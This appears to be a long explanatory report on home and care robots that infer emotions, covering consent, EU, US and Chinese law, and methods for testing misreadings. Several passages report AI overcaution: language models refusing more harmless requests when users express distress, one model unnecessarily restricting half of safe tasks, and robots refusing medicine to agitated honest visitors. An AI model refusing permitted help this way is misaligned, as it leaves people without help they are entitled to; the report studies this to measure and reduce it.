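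Some philosophers argue that a robot's warm manner need not be deceptive, because people should judge robots by their behaviour, just as patients value a nurse's kindness without knowing what the nurse feels. John Danaher, who holds a similar view, considers it much worse for a robot to hide an ability it has than to suggest one it lacks. People who don't realise a robot is watching may reveal a secret, while wrongly thinking they are watched may make them too careful. On this view, it is a serious wrong for a robot to hide that it reads emotions, even if its painted smile is harmless.

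Berzuk and colleagues accept that every social robot creates some false impressions, and they recommend reducing those that affect consent rather than banning the robots. Their argument is a strong reason not to let a robot ask for consent in its own warm voice, but a weaker objection to consent from an adult who decides in advance, knows the error rates and has a real alternative.

### What people say they accept

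Surveys suggest that many people would refuse consent. Andrew McStay, who studies emotion recognition at Bangor University, surveyed 2,068 people in the UK. About half objected to emotion detection in any form. About three in ten would accept it if it did not identify them, and fewer than one in ten if it did. People would have little anonymity around a robot in a family kitchen, because the household usually knows who was there.

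Objections are even stronger in the workplace. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of US adults opposed employers using face recognition to analyse workers' expressions. Neither survey was about home robots, and people might answer differently about a robot that could call an ambulance, or if they knew how often the readings were wrong.

### Asking in practice

A company can build some of the conditions of consent into the robot. These four measures are practical with existing technology:

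- **A visible signal.** One light could show that the camera is on, and a different one that software is inferring emotions. The lights should cover every camera, including any outside the robot's "eyes", and a sound could inform people who can't see them.
- **Off by default for visitors.** The robot should infer emotions only from people who have chosen to switch this on.
- **Processing on the device.** The robot can analyse a recording in its own memory and delete it seconds later, so that the maker never receives it.
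- **Equal service after refusal.** Someone who says no should get the same help, about as quickly.

The second measure is hard to carry out. To tell that someone is a visitor, a robot might compare their face with the faces of the family, which means analysing the visitor's face before they have agreed to anything. The robot could avoid this by keeping emotion recognition off unless an owner wears a wristband or carries a phone that switches it on. It would still have to distinguish the owner's voice and face from those of other people in the room.

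On-device processing makes leaks less likely, but the robot can still infer an emotion and act on it. Keeping the recording in the house does little to help a visitor whom the robot wrongly refuses.

Equal service also means that a refusal must not lower a person's trust score. Someone may cover the camera because of a bad experience with surveillance, or because they are in their nightclothes. If the robot unlocks the cabinet in ten seconds for people who agree but makes those who refuse wait three minutes for a human operator, people will feel pressure to agree. Using the same check for everyone would avoid this.

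### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. The version that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, whether or not the data could identify the person.

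The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, use many examples to explain how the European Commission interprets this definition. They aren't binding on courts. In one example, a system that detects a smile is doing emotion recognition only if it also infers an emotion, such as happiness. The table applies the same reasoning to a robot.

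| What the robot concludes | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| "The visitor is frowning" | No, because it only describes an expression |
| "The visitor is angry", from the face | Yes |
| "The visitor means to steal", from gestures | Yes, because intentions count too |
| "The patient is in pain", from the face | No, because pain is a physical state |
| "Her pulse has been high for ten minutes" | No, because it infers no emotion |
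| "She is anxious", from her pulse | Yes, because heartbeat data can be biometric |

A designer probably couldn't avoid the definition by having the robot turn a frown directly into a lower trust score, without using the word "angry", if the score estimated whether the visitor meant to deceive. The definition covers intentions as well as emotions. The Commission also warns companies against evading the rules by relabelling an emotion as an "attitude".

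Suppose the visitor says, "Please hurry, she's in terrible pain." If the robot infers fear from the pitch and loudness of a voice recording, it is using biometric data, so the definition applies. The definition probably does not apply if the robot infers fear only from a written transcript. The Commission gives the example of software that analyses the tone of an article, which falls outside the definition, but a transcript of live speech is a less certain case. A transcript that also records pauses and every "um" would be closer to biometric data, because it preserves how the person spoke.

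This distinction doesn't closely match what the technology can do. El-Tawil and colleagues found that words were a better guide than tone to how pleasant or unpleasant speakers felt, so a company could analyze words, the more revealing method, and face fewer rules. The Misty robot that responded to frustration used transcripts, so it would probably fall outside the definition.

### Work, school and care homes

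Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the companies that sell such systems for this purpose and the organisations that use them. It protects job applicants, contractors and volunteers as well as employees. The ban applies even if workers consent, so the question of whether they could refuse freely does not arise.

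The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a medical device with the CE mark, by which the maker declares that it meets EU rules. Helping an autistic student or employee can qualify, but monitoring workers for general stress, burnout or depression does not. A safety reason must concern life or health. An employer might be allowed to detect stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not use the readings to judge that person's performance.

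Protecting property does not count as a safety reason, so the ban would apply if a care home tried to prevent theft by using a robot to look for guilt or fear in nurses who opened the opioid cabinet. The home would get better evidence by recording who opened the cabinet and counting the tablets.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers systems that infer only intentions. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban, while the European Commission includes them. An employer could therefore argue that its lie-detecting robot looks for an intention to deceive, not an emotion. Until a court settles this, employers would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

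The Commission places care robots in the medical field outside the ban, so a robot may read the emotions of patients and residents, unlike those of staff, if it meets the other rules. Because the robot will sometimes record nurses too, the home must take steps to avoid analysing them and make sure that any accidental readings don't harm them. A robot that obeyed a nurse less readily because she looked tense would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

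Shops have more freedom with customers. In the Commission's view, a supermarket or bank may use cameras to look for people who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it doesn't track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. The ban would therefore not stop a shopping mall's guide robot from judging visitors' intentions, although other rules might.

The AI Act also bans some forms of social scoring, in which a system evaluates people over time from their behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. A robot that stored a daughter's distress after a quarrel at work and later refused her requests could come close to this. Whether a household trust score counts as a "social score" is untested.

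The other ban covers systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, including those that exploit their age or disability. According to the Act's introduction, people can be aware of a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it. Berzuk and colleagues make much the same point. But the ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A robot that talked a lonely man into sharing his moods might not meet that test.

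### Telling people, and checking the robot

Outside workplaces and schools, the AI Act mostly relies on informing people and on duties for makers. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says the notice can use standard icons if people will recognise them, but that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. The duty also applies when an organisation analyses a recording later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*.

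People who have been notified have not necessarily consented. An airport could meet its duty to notify travellers by putting a clear sign beside its guide robot, even if they had no other way to ask for directions. Data protection law might still require the airport to offer them a choice.

Emotion recognition that the AI Act doesn't ban is generally "high-risk". Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, even a smartwatch that detects feelings from heart rate is high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. A robot that judged its owner's mood from heart rate would presumably be high-risk too.

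These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
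| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices |

The amendment also exempts models already on sale. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a robot in November 2027, it can keep selling that model after the deadline without meeting the high-risk rules, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to launch early and could discourage them from improving a poor emotion recogniser.

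Robots may also count as machinery, which the amendment moves to separate safety rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to those rules, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. This change covers AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine's safety. Emotion recognition is on a different list, so the December 2027 date should still apply to it.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all personal data, including voice recordings and transcripts if they relate to an identifiable person. Any organisation that uses them needs a legal basis, such as consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A robot that accepted a spoken "yes" but required a letter to withdraw consent would break that last rule.

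Some data have stronger protection, and an organisation usually needs explicit consent or another special reason to use them. These include health data, and biometric data only when they are used to identify someone, which is a narrower test than the AI Act's. A robot that estimated a stranger's mood from their face, without trying to recognise them, might therefore not be using specially protected data. It would be if the reading revealed something about the person's health, such as depression.

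The GDPR and the AI Act treat the main ways of judging trustworthiness differently. A robot that keeps a track record of each person, as Pepper did in the sticker game, has to recognise their faces. The GDPR's strictest rules would apply to that, but the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition would not. Roughly the reverse is true for a robot that reads strangers' emotions without identifying them. Earlier evidence favours a track record as a guide to reliability, but keeping one requires the robot to store more about each person. A resident could reasonably accept one method and refuse the other.

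The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone urgent medicine could qualify. If such a decision is based on consent, the person must be able to get a human to review it, but a review the next morning would be little help to a woman with chest pain.

### Lie detectors and biometric laws in the United States

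The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts lie detectors at work. It bars most private employers from asking or requiring workers or job applicants to take a lie-detector test, and from punishing those who refuse. The Act's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge a person's honesty. A robot that told a care agency which of its workers seemed to be lying could well meet that definition.

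The Act has exceptions for government employers and for some private employers, such as security firms, companies that handle controlled drugs and companies investigating a theft. The exceptions for private employers allow only polygraph tests, under strict conditions. A robot with a camera is not a polygraph, so a pharmacy could not use these exceptions to judge its staff with such a robot.

Massachusetts has its own ban on lie detectors in employment. In 2024, a federal judge there allowed a job applicant to proceed with a lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS. The applicant alleged that CVS had used software to analyse applicants' facial expressions in video interviews and assess qualities such as integrity. The judge did not decide whether the software was a lie detector, but the case shows that old polygraph laws may apply to newer systems.

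State biometric laws protect people outside work too. Illinois requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law does not list heart rate or skin conductance as protected identifiers. Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures similar identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

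A visitor may have trouble using the Illinois law against a robot's maker. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a man who did not use Facebook sued Meta for analysing his face in photographs his friends had uploaded. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2024 because the data Facebook created from non-users' faces could not identify them. A robot's maker could make the same argument about software that measured a visitor's frown without identifying the visitor.

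Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) is broader in that its definition of health data includes vital signs, bodily functions, and health information that a company infers from other data. A company would therefore generally need consent to collect a visitor's pulse, unless it needed the data to provide something the visitor had asked for. The law does not protect people in their role as employees.

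### China and the IEEE standard

China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) treats biometric and health data as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. Companies that rely on consent must get separate consent for sensitive data, so a single agreement covering everything the robot does would not be enough. A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14.

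Further rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. They generally require a device to store face data locally and not send it over the internet, unless the person gives separate consent or another law allows it. A company also can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. These rules cover identifying people, so they don't directly limit software that only estimates how a person feels.

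In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for humanlike AI companions. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and step in if users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. EU lawmakers have treated emotion recognition mainly as a danger to people, while the Chinese draft also treats it as a way to protect them. Such checks could help someone in a crisis, but a company would have to monitor every user's emotions to find that person, and its readings could be wrong.

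In 2024, IEEE, an international engineering organisation, published IEEE 7014, a standard on "emulated empathy". It covers systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions, and sets out ethical practices for designing and using them. Companies can choose whether to follow it, but a care home could make compliance a contractual condition of buying a robot. The standard gives no rights to a visitor who has no contract.

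### What remains uncovered at home

Many of these rules apply to organisations but not to private households. The AI Act places its duties for users on "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a robot for a purely personal activity. The family therefore doesn't have to tell visitors that its robot reads emotions. The table shows how far each set of rules applies in a private home.

| Rules | Do they restrict a family's own use? | What protection remains |
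|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duty to inform | No | The maker must make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| AI Act: high-risk rules | No | The maker must meet them from December 2027, except for exempt older models |
| GDPR | No, if the use is purely domestic | A company that receives and uses the data must comply |
| US lie-detector law | Not for family or guests | It may protect a worker whom an agency sends |
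| Illinois biometric law | Possibly, because its definition of a private entity includes individuals | It applies to companies that collect face scans or voiceprints |
| Washington health-data law | No | It applies to businesses |
| China's personal information law | No, if the use is for family affairs | It applies to companies that handle the data |
| IEEE 7014 | No | The maker may follow it voluntarily |

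In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that the household exception did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A robot that watched the pavement from a front window might likewise bring its owner under data protection law.

The law is less clear for a care worker in a private home. The Commission defines a workplace broadly enough to include a client's house, so the ban would apply if her agency used the robot to read her emotions. If the family did so for its own reasons, it might argue that this was a purely personal activity. That argument would be weaker if the family were her employer.

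On-device processing creates another gap. It protects privacy because the maker never receives the recordings, but the maker may then have few duties under the GDPR, and the family may have none. A visitor who wants a copy of a reading or a correction could have nobody to ask. In such a home, the robot's default settings mainly determine whether it reads a visitor's emotions.

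## How could evaluation catch misreadings?

Before a maker chooses its robot's default settings, it needs to know how often the robot misreads people and what happens to them when it does. These need separate tests, because a robot could pass an accuracy test and still harm people. For example, it might correctly recognise that a visitor is afraid and refuse to unlock the medicine cabinet because of it. Another robot might mistake the visitor's fear for anger but unlock the cabinet anyway, so the mistake does no harm.

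### Choosing the correct answers

To score a robot's readings, testers need something to compare them with. Most collections of faces and voices come with observers' labels, which describe the emotion the observers perceived. El-Tawil and colleagues found that such labels can be a poor guide to what speakers report feeling, and the same gap appears in written conversation. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in staged customer-service chats labelled their own emotions, and outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement between the two groups averaged about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

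Testers should therefore collect both kinds of label. They could ask each volunteer to rate their own valence and arousal straight after meeting the robot, before seeing its reading, and ask observers to rate the recording separately. If the robot's readings match the observers' ratings but not the volunteers', more training on observers' labels is unlikely to help. If they match neither, the fault may lie in the sensors or the software. Self-reports can be wrong too, because people forget or feel embarrassed, so the form should let people answer "I don't know".

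### Testing on strangers

The software must also be tested on people who are absent from its training data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested seven versions of voice-emotion software from five published papers in two ways. They first divided the recordings at random, as many researchers do, so the same speakers appeared in training and testing. Then they tested the software only on speakers who were not in the training data. Accuracy fell every time, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The table gives three of the results. Each collection of recordings has seven emotions, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

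| Software | Speakers in the collection | Accuracy on familiar speakers | Accuracy on new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 with a small classifier | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| EmoFormer | 107 | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| A convolutional network | 4 | 88.1% | 25.0% |

In these collections each actor performs every emotion, so software can learn how a particular actor sounds when angry. Some researchers made this easier by creating altered copies of the recordings, for example with a different pitch, before splitting the data into training and test sets, so their test sets contained near-copies of the training recordings. The wav2vec2 system's performance dropped least on unfamiliar speakers, perhaps because it had already learned from a large amount of other speech. A small drop can also result from poor performance on familiar speakers, as it did for one model.

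One person who appears in both the training and test data can distort a result. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a study of wrist motion sensors, found that an existing dataset's test set contained a copy of one training participant's data under a different number. Every model the researchers trained recognised that participant's movements best. For a home robot, testers should hold out whole households, since relatives may share an accent, a kitchen and a camera angle.

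### Confidence and abstention

A robot that says it is 90% sure should be right about 90% of the time. This match between confidence and results is called calibration, and testers can measure it by sorting readings into groups with similar confidence:

calibration error = Σ (n<sub>k</sub> / N) × |a<sub>k</sub> − c<sub>k</sub>|

Here N is the total number of readings, n<sub>k</sub> is the number in group k, a<sub>k</sub> is the share of those that were right, and c<sub>k</sub> is their average confidence. Suppose a robot makes 100 readings with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, so its confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average.

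Lin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Emotion as a Distribution*, found that software that labels emotions from speech and transcripts was overconfident on new speakers, with a calibration error of about 0.20. They reduced the error to about 0.02 by dividing the software's internal scores by a number called the temperature, which averaged about 2.7, before turning them into probabilities. If software had given one of two labels a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, a temperature of 2.7 would change the odds to 19<sup>1/2.7</sup>, or about 3 to 1, and the probability to 75%. The correction doesn't change which label the software chooses. Lin and colleagues chose the temperature using recordings they had kept out of the final test, as any maker should.

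Observers supplied the correct answers in that test, so a confidence of 75% means a 75% chance of agreeing with them. The chance of matching what the speaker felt could be much lower. A correction may also stop working when conditions change. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) cites research in which neural networks were poorly calibrated on corrupted images. Testers should check a robot's confidence in a dim kitchen with the television on, as well as in the laboratory.

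A robot that can estimate its own uncertainty can abstain, or give no reading, when that uncertainty is high. Lin and colleagues let their software skip the 20% of recordings for which its estimates of valence and arousal were most spread out. Accuracy on the rest rose from 70.5% to 74.3%. At those rates, out of 1,000 recordings, the software would skip about 89 that it would have misread and 111 that it would have read correctly, and it would still misread about 206 of the remaining 800. Skipping recordings based on the software's confidence in its chosen label worked better, but abstention clearly can't remove most errors from a weak recogniser.

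Testers should count abstentions separately for different groups of people. If a robot abstained on 10% of visitors with light skin and 40% of those with dark skin, its accuracy on the remaining visitors might still look equal for both groups. Whether the difference did harm would depend on what the robot did next. The robot should treat an abstention as a missing reading and never as a reason for suspicion.

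### An audit of two face collections

Developers often test facial software on photographs from the internet, on the assumption that these show natural expressions. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked this for AffectNet and the Real-world Affective Faces Database, two of the most popular collections. They drew 381 images from the former and 380 from the latter, with equal numbers for each emotion label, and looked for signs of posing:

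- a smile with parted lips but without raised cheeks
- a recognisable actor in a film or television scene
- a plain, single-colour background, as in a stock photograph
- a person looking straight at the camera in bright light that did not come from the sun

By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the other sample were posed. Software that does well on posed pictures may do worse on a visitor who isn't posing.

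The exact percentages are uncertain because cheek movement is a doubtful sign of a genuine smile, and some people look straight at a camera without posing. Both collections also contain far more happy faces than any other kind, so the share of posed images in a whole collection could differ from the share in a balanced sample.

Khan and Stinson also looked for racial bias in two recognisers, one trained on each collection. They ran both on FairFace, a set of photographs that observers had labelled by apparent race, and examined 2,650 of the results, aiming for equal numbers for each combination of race and predicted emotion. The table covers people the software labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

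| Apparent race | Share who were smiling | Share with a neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

Chance could explain only one difference in the table, the one between Latino and White people for smiles. Only 4% of the images in the audited samples showed people with the darkest skin, which may be part of the cause of the other differences.

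These figures are easy to misinterpret. They give the share of negative labels that went to smiling people, but a robot's maker needs the share of smiling people who get a negative label. The first share can differ between two groups even when the software treats smiling people in both identically. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 people, the software wrongly gives 5% of smiling people a negative label and gives 65% of unsmiling people one. If 800 people in the first group are smiling, 40 of its 170 negative labels go to smiling people, or 24%. If 900 people in the second group are smiling, 45 of its 110 negative labels do, or 41%.

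The audit is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how often the software misreads people in each group. To measure that, testers could show the software a fixed number of smiling people from each group and count the mistakes. They would need enough people in each group to estimate the error rate precisely. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials, and about 10 after 100. The same arithmetic applies to the number of people tested in each group.

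### Does a misreading change how the robot treats someone?

A staged trial can show whether agitation makes a robot less willing to help. Testers could build a copy of the kitchen, fill its medicine cabinet with dummy tablets, and have every volunteer make a request in the same words. They would assign volunteers at random to be calm or agitated, and honest or dishonest.

In the honest sessions, an actor plays the woman with chest pain in the next room. In the dishonest ones, the room is empty and the volunteer's task is to get the painkillers. Volunteers in the calm group sit quietly for ten minutes beforehand, while those in the agitated group run up the stairs and have a short deadline. The testers also ask the volunteers how agitated they felt, to check that the preparation worked.

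Suppose 200 people take part in each kind of session. With invented results, the refusals might be:

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 16 of 200 (8%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Agitated | 36 of 200 (18%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

The key figure is the refusal rate for agitated honest people minus the rate for calm honest people, which here is 18% − 8% = 10 percentage points. A fair robot should score close to zero, since the request and the truth are the same in both cases. The dishonest sessions are necessary because a robot that never refused anyone would also score zero. Here, agitation raises refusals by ten points for both honest and dishonest people, so the robot is penalising agitation without getting any better at distinguishing the two groups.

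The testers should count failures to help as well as outright refusals. For example, a robot might tell a frightened visitor to take a deep breath but leave the cabinet locked. The testers should also record how many questions the robot asks and how long it takes to act.

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on language models, using only text. They added a statement of distress to the beginning of harmless and harmful requests from existing safety tests, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. They counted any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal, including one that offered only reassurance. Adding distress raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B, and from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. The key figure would be about 17 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. Both models still refused almost all the harmful requests.

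These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently. A harmless request can also be dishonest, since a thief can ask politely for heart tablets. But the experiment shows that a model can become less helpful to distressed people even if nobody designed it to judge their emotions, so a maker should run the trial on any robot that uses a language model.

### How many people would the trial need?

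Another 400 honest volunteers would give slightly different results by chance. The standard error measures how much the difference between two rates tends to vary:

standard error = √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) / n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) / n<sub>2</sub>)

With rates of 18% and 8% and 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200), or about 3.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 10-point difference, from about 3.5 to 16.5 points. The robot very probably treats agitated people worse, but the effect could be small or large. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 23 points, which includes zero, so the same robot might appear to have no problem.

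To plan a trial, testers can start from the smallest difference they want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × (p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

An evaluation needs about 174 people in each group to tell a rate of 18% from one of 8%, and about 586 to tell 13% from 8%. It also needs more people when the rates are closer to 50%. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials for each robot.

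A perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the robot refuses none of 300 agitated honest people. If its true rate of wrongful refusal were u, the chance of seeing no refusals would be (1 − u)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, using a formula from *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

u = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

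If a robot wrongly refuses no one in n trials, its true rate of wrongful refusals could still plausibly be as high as about 3 / n. For a test of 300 people, one trial each, that is 1%, or 100 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 similar emergencies. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no wrongful refusals. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 30 of the 300 people were autistic, the rate for autistic people could still plausibly be almost 10%.

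This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 people each made ten requests, a robot that got on well with someone once would probably do so again, so the 300 results would contain less information than results from 300 people. The effective number of trials is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of requests per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. With ten requests each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55, and the plausible rate of wrongful refusal rises to about 5%. The robot's memory can create the same problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that jobs within one run depend on what earlier jobs left behind, so treating the jobs as independent would make the results look too certain. Testers should clear the robot's trust scores between volunteers.

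### Removing the emotion input

The trial should include a version of the robot that receives no emotion readings. If that version makes equally good decisions, the readings add risk without benefit.

Suppose this version refuses 8% of honest people and 45% of dishonest ones, however agitated they are. If half of all visitors are agitated, the original robot refuses 13% of honest people and 50% of dishonest ones on average. Among 2,000 visitors, of whom 20 are thieves, the results would be:

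| | Thieves refused | Honest visitors refused |
|---|---|---|
| With emotion readings | 10 | 257 |
| Without emotion readings | 9 | 158 |

The robot with emotion readings turns away about 99 more honest people for each extra thief it stops. A designer could compare that ratio with the losses used to set the refusal threshold.

Testers can save time by running both versions on the same recordings, which also removes differences between volunteers. The comparison is valid only until the two versions act differently. If one asks a question and the other unlocks the cabinet, the recording can't show how the visitor would have reacted to each. Engineers should also train the second version without emotion readings from the start. If they instead replace each reading with a zero, the software may treat the zero as "very unpleasant" rather than "unknown".

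*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) makes this kind of comparison in simulation. The robot receives commands that may be unsafe, and it can obey, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. When the researchers hid the simulated person's valence and arousal from the robot, the share of risky commands it obeyed with harmful results rose from 1.7% to 3.1%. Its F1 score for refusing at the right times fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

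That result is weaker evidence for emotion readings than it appears, because the comparison did not remove emotion completely. In the simulator, whether a refusal is justified depends on the true risk and a threshold based partly on the simulated person's valence. Both versions of the robot had access to that threshold, so the F1 score measures agreement with a rule that already includes emotion. The version without the readings also refused less often, about 9.5 times per episode compared with 14.2, which may explain the extra harm. For a real robot, testers would have to define the right decision without using emotion, for example by whether there was a patient in the next room.

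### What a staged trial misses

Testers can't ethically make volunteers as frightened as someone who believes a woman is about to die. Volunteers can run upstairs to raise their pulse and then act afraid, but acted fear may be more obvious than real fear, and the robot might react to it more strongly than it would to real fear at home. Real terror could also affect a person's speech in ways that no volunteer would imitate. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty with physical hazards by using generated videos, because staging rare dangers is unsafe or impractical.

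Volunteers in a trial differ from the people a robot will meet. They have agreed to let it read their emotions, so the trial excludes anyone who would object. They face no penalty for lying, so they have less to lose than a thief would. A trial may also leave out people with dementia, Parkinson's disease or little English unless the testers make an effort to include them, which would be a serious omission when testing a care robot.

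A ten-minute visit also can't reveal problems that build up over weeks, such as a daughter's trust score falling each time she comes home upset. Some volunteers should return several times, and the testers shouldn't clear the robot's memory of them between visits. Trials can't reproduce some emergencies, so a maker could also run the emotion software in homes whose occupants and regular visitors have agreed. The robot would act without using the emotion readings, but record what it would have done with them.

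For these reasons, if a robot treats calm and agitated honest people very differently, that is good evidence of a problem. A small difference only justifies moving on to careful use in real homes.

### Checks after the robot is sold

Once the robot is in use, somebody must be able to find out why it refused a request. A useful log entry would contain:

- the request and the time
- the emotion reading and its confidence, or a note that the robot abstained
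- what the robot did, and what it would have done without the reading
- the result of any later check, such as whether the woman answered
- the version of the software

The third item is especially useful because it identifies the cases where the emotion reading changed the robot's decision. The maker can remove the reading if it never changes a decision, or, if it often makes the robot refuse help it would otherwise have given, investigate those cases first.

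The robot can also ask people whether it has understood them, which gives the maker self-reports from real life. A visitor in a hurry may ignore the question, and a polite one may agree with a wrong reading. A neutral question such as "How are you feeling?" would produce better evidence than "You're angry, aren't you?"

A person whom the robot refuses needs a quick way to appeal to a human who can overrule it. Appeals also reveal mistakes, but they miss many because some people give up and go home. Reviewers can estimate how many by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose a company's robots refuse 1,000 requests, 40 people appeal, and reviewers find that 30 of the appeals were justified. If reviewers then check 100 of the other 960 refusals at random and find 20 mistakes, the estimated total is 30 + 0.2 × 960 = 222 mistakes.

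Incident reports can reveal harm that a company's trials did not predict. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds few comprehensive safety frameworks for service robots and calls for standardised incident reporting, logging and analysis after accidents. Drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The same limitation would apply to reports about robots. One report of a robot refusing a frightened visitor would justify an investigation, but a company could not conclude from a year without reports that its robot was safe.

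Any software update can change the results. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, distress had more than five times as large an effect on one model as on the other, though the two models are similar in size. A company that replaced its robot's language model could therefore make the robot much less fair to distressed people without changing the emotion software. After each update, the company should rerun the tests on the stored recordings and recheck the calibration. After a major change, it should also repeat the staged trial.

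### Do existing benchmarks and standards cover this?

Several recent benchmarks test parts of the problem. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to home life, a simulation in which AI models control a household robot through 750 scored episodes. In some episodes, the robot has to notice how someone feels from at least two signs, such as a bowed head and downcast eyes, and respond suitably without inventing a cause. A robot that noticed a visitor's fear and attributed it to guilt would fail. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 83.5% of all episodes.

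But the feelings are always clearly positive or clearly negative, so these episodes don't test whether a robot abstains when the signs are ambiguous. The residents are simulated, and none of the 15 skills in the benchmark is deciding whether a distressed person is telling the truth. Kim and colleagues reversed household rules in 11 episodes, for example by having children served before their elders, to check that models were following the rules they had been given. Testers could adapt this method by reversing a visitor's emotion and seeing whether the decision changed.

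Cui and colleagues' benchmark has 1,632 tasks in which a model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, add precautions, recover from a failure or call a human. It measures excessive caution, which most safety tests ignore. On tasks with a single image, Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request, but it unnecessarily restricted 49% of the safe ones. The benchmark covers risks from physical hazards, unclear instructions and harmful intentions. Adding pairs of images in which a calm person and an agitated person make the same request would make it much more like the staged trial.

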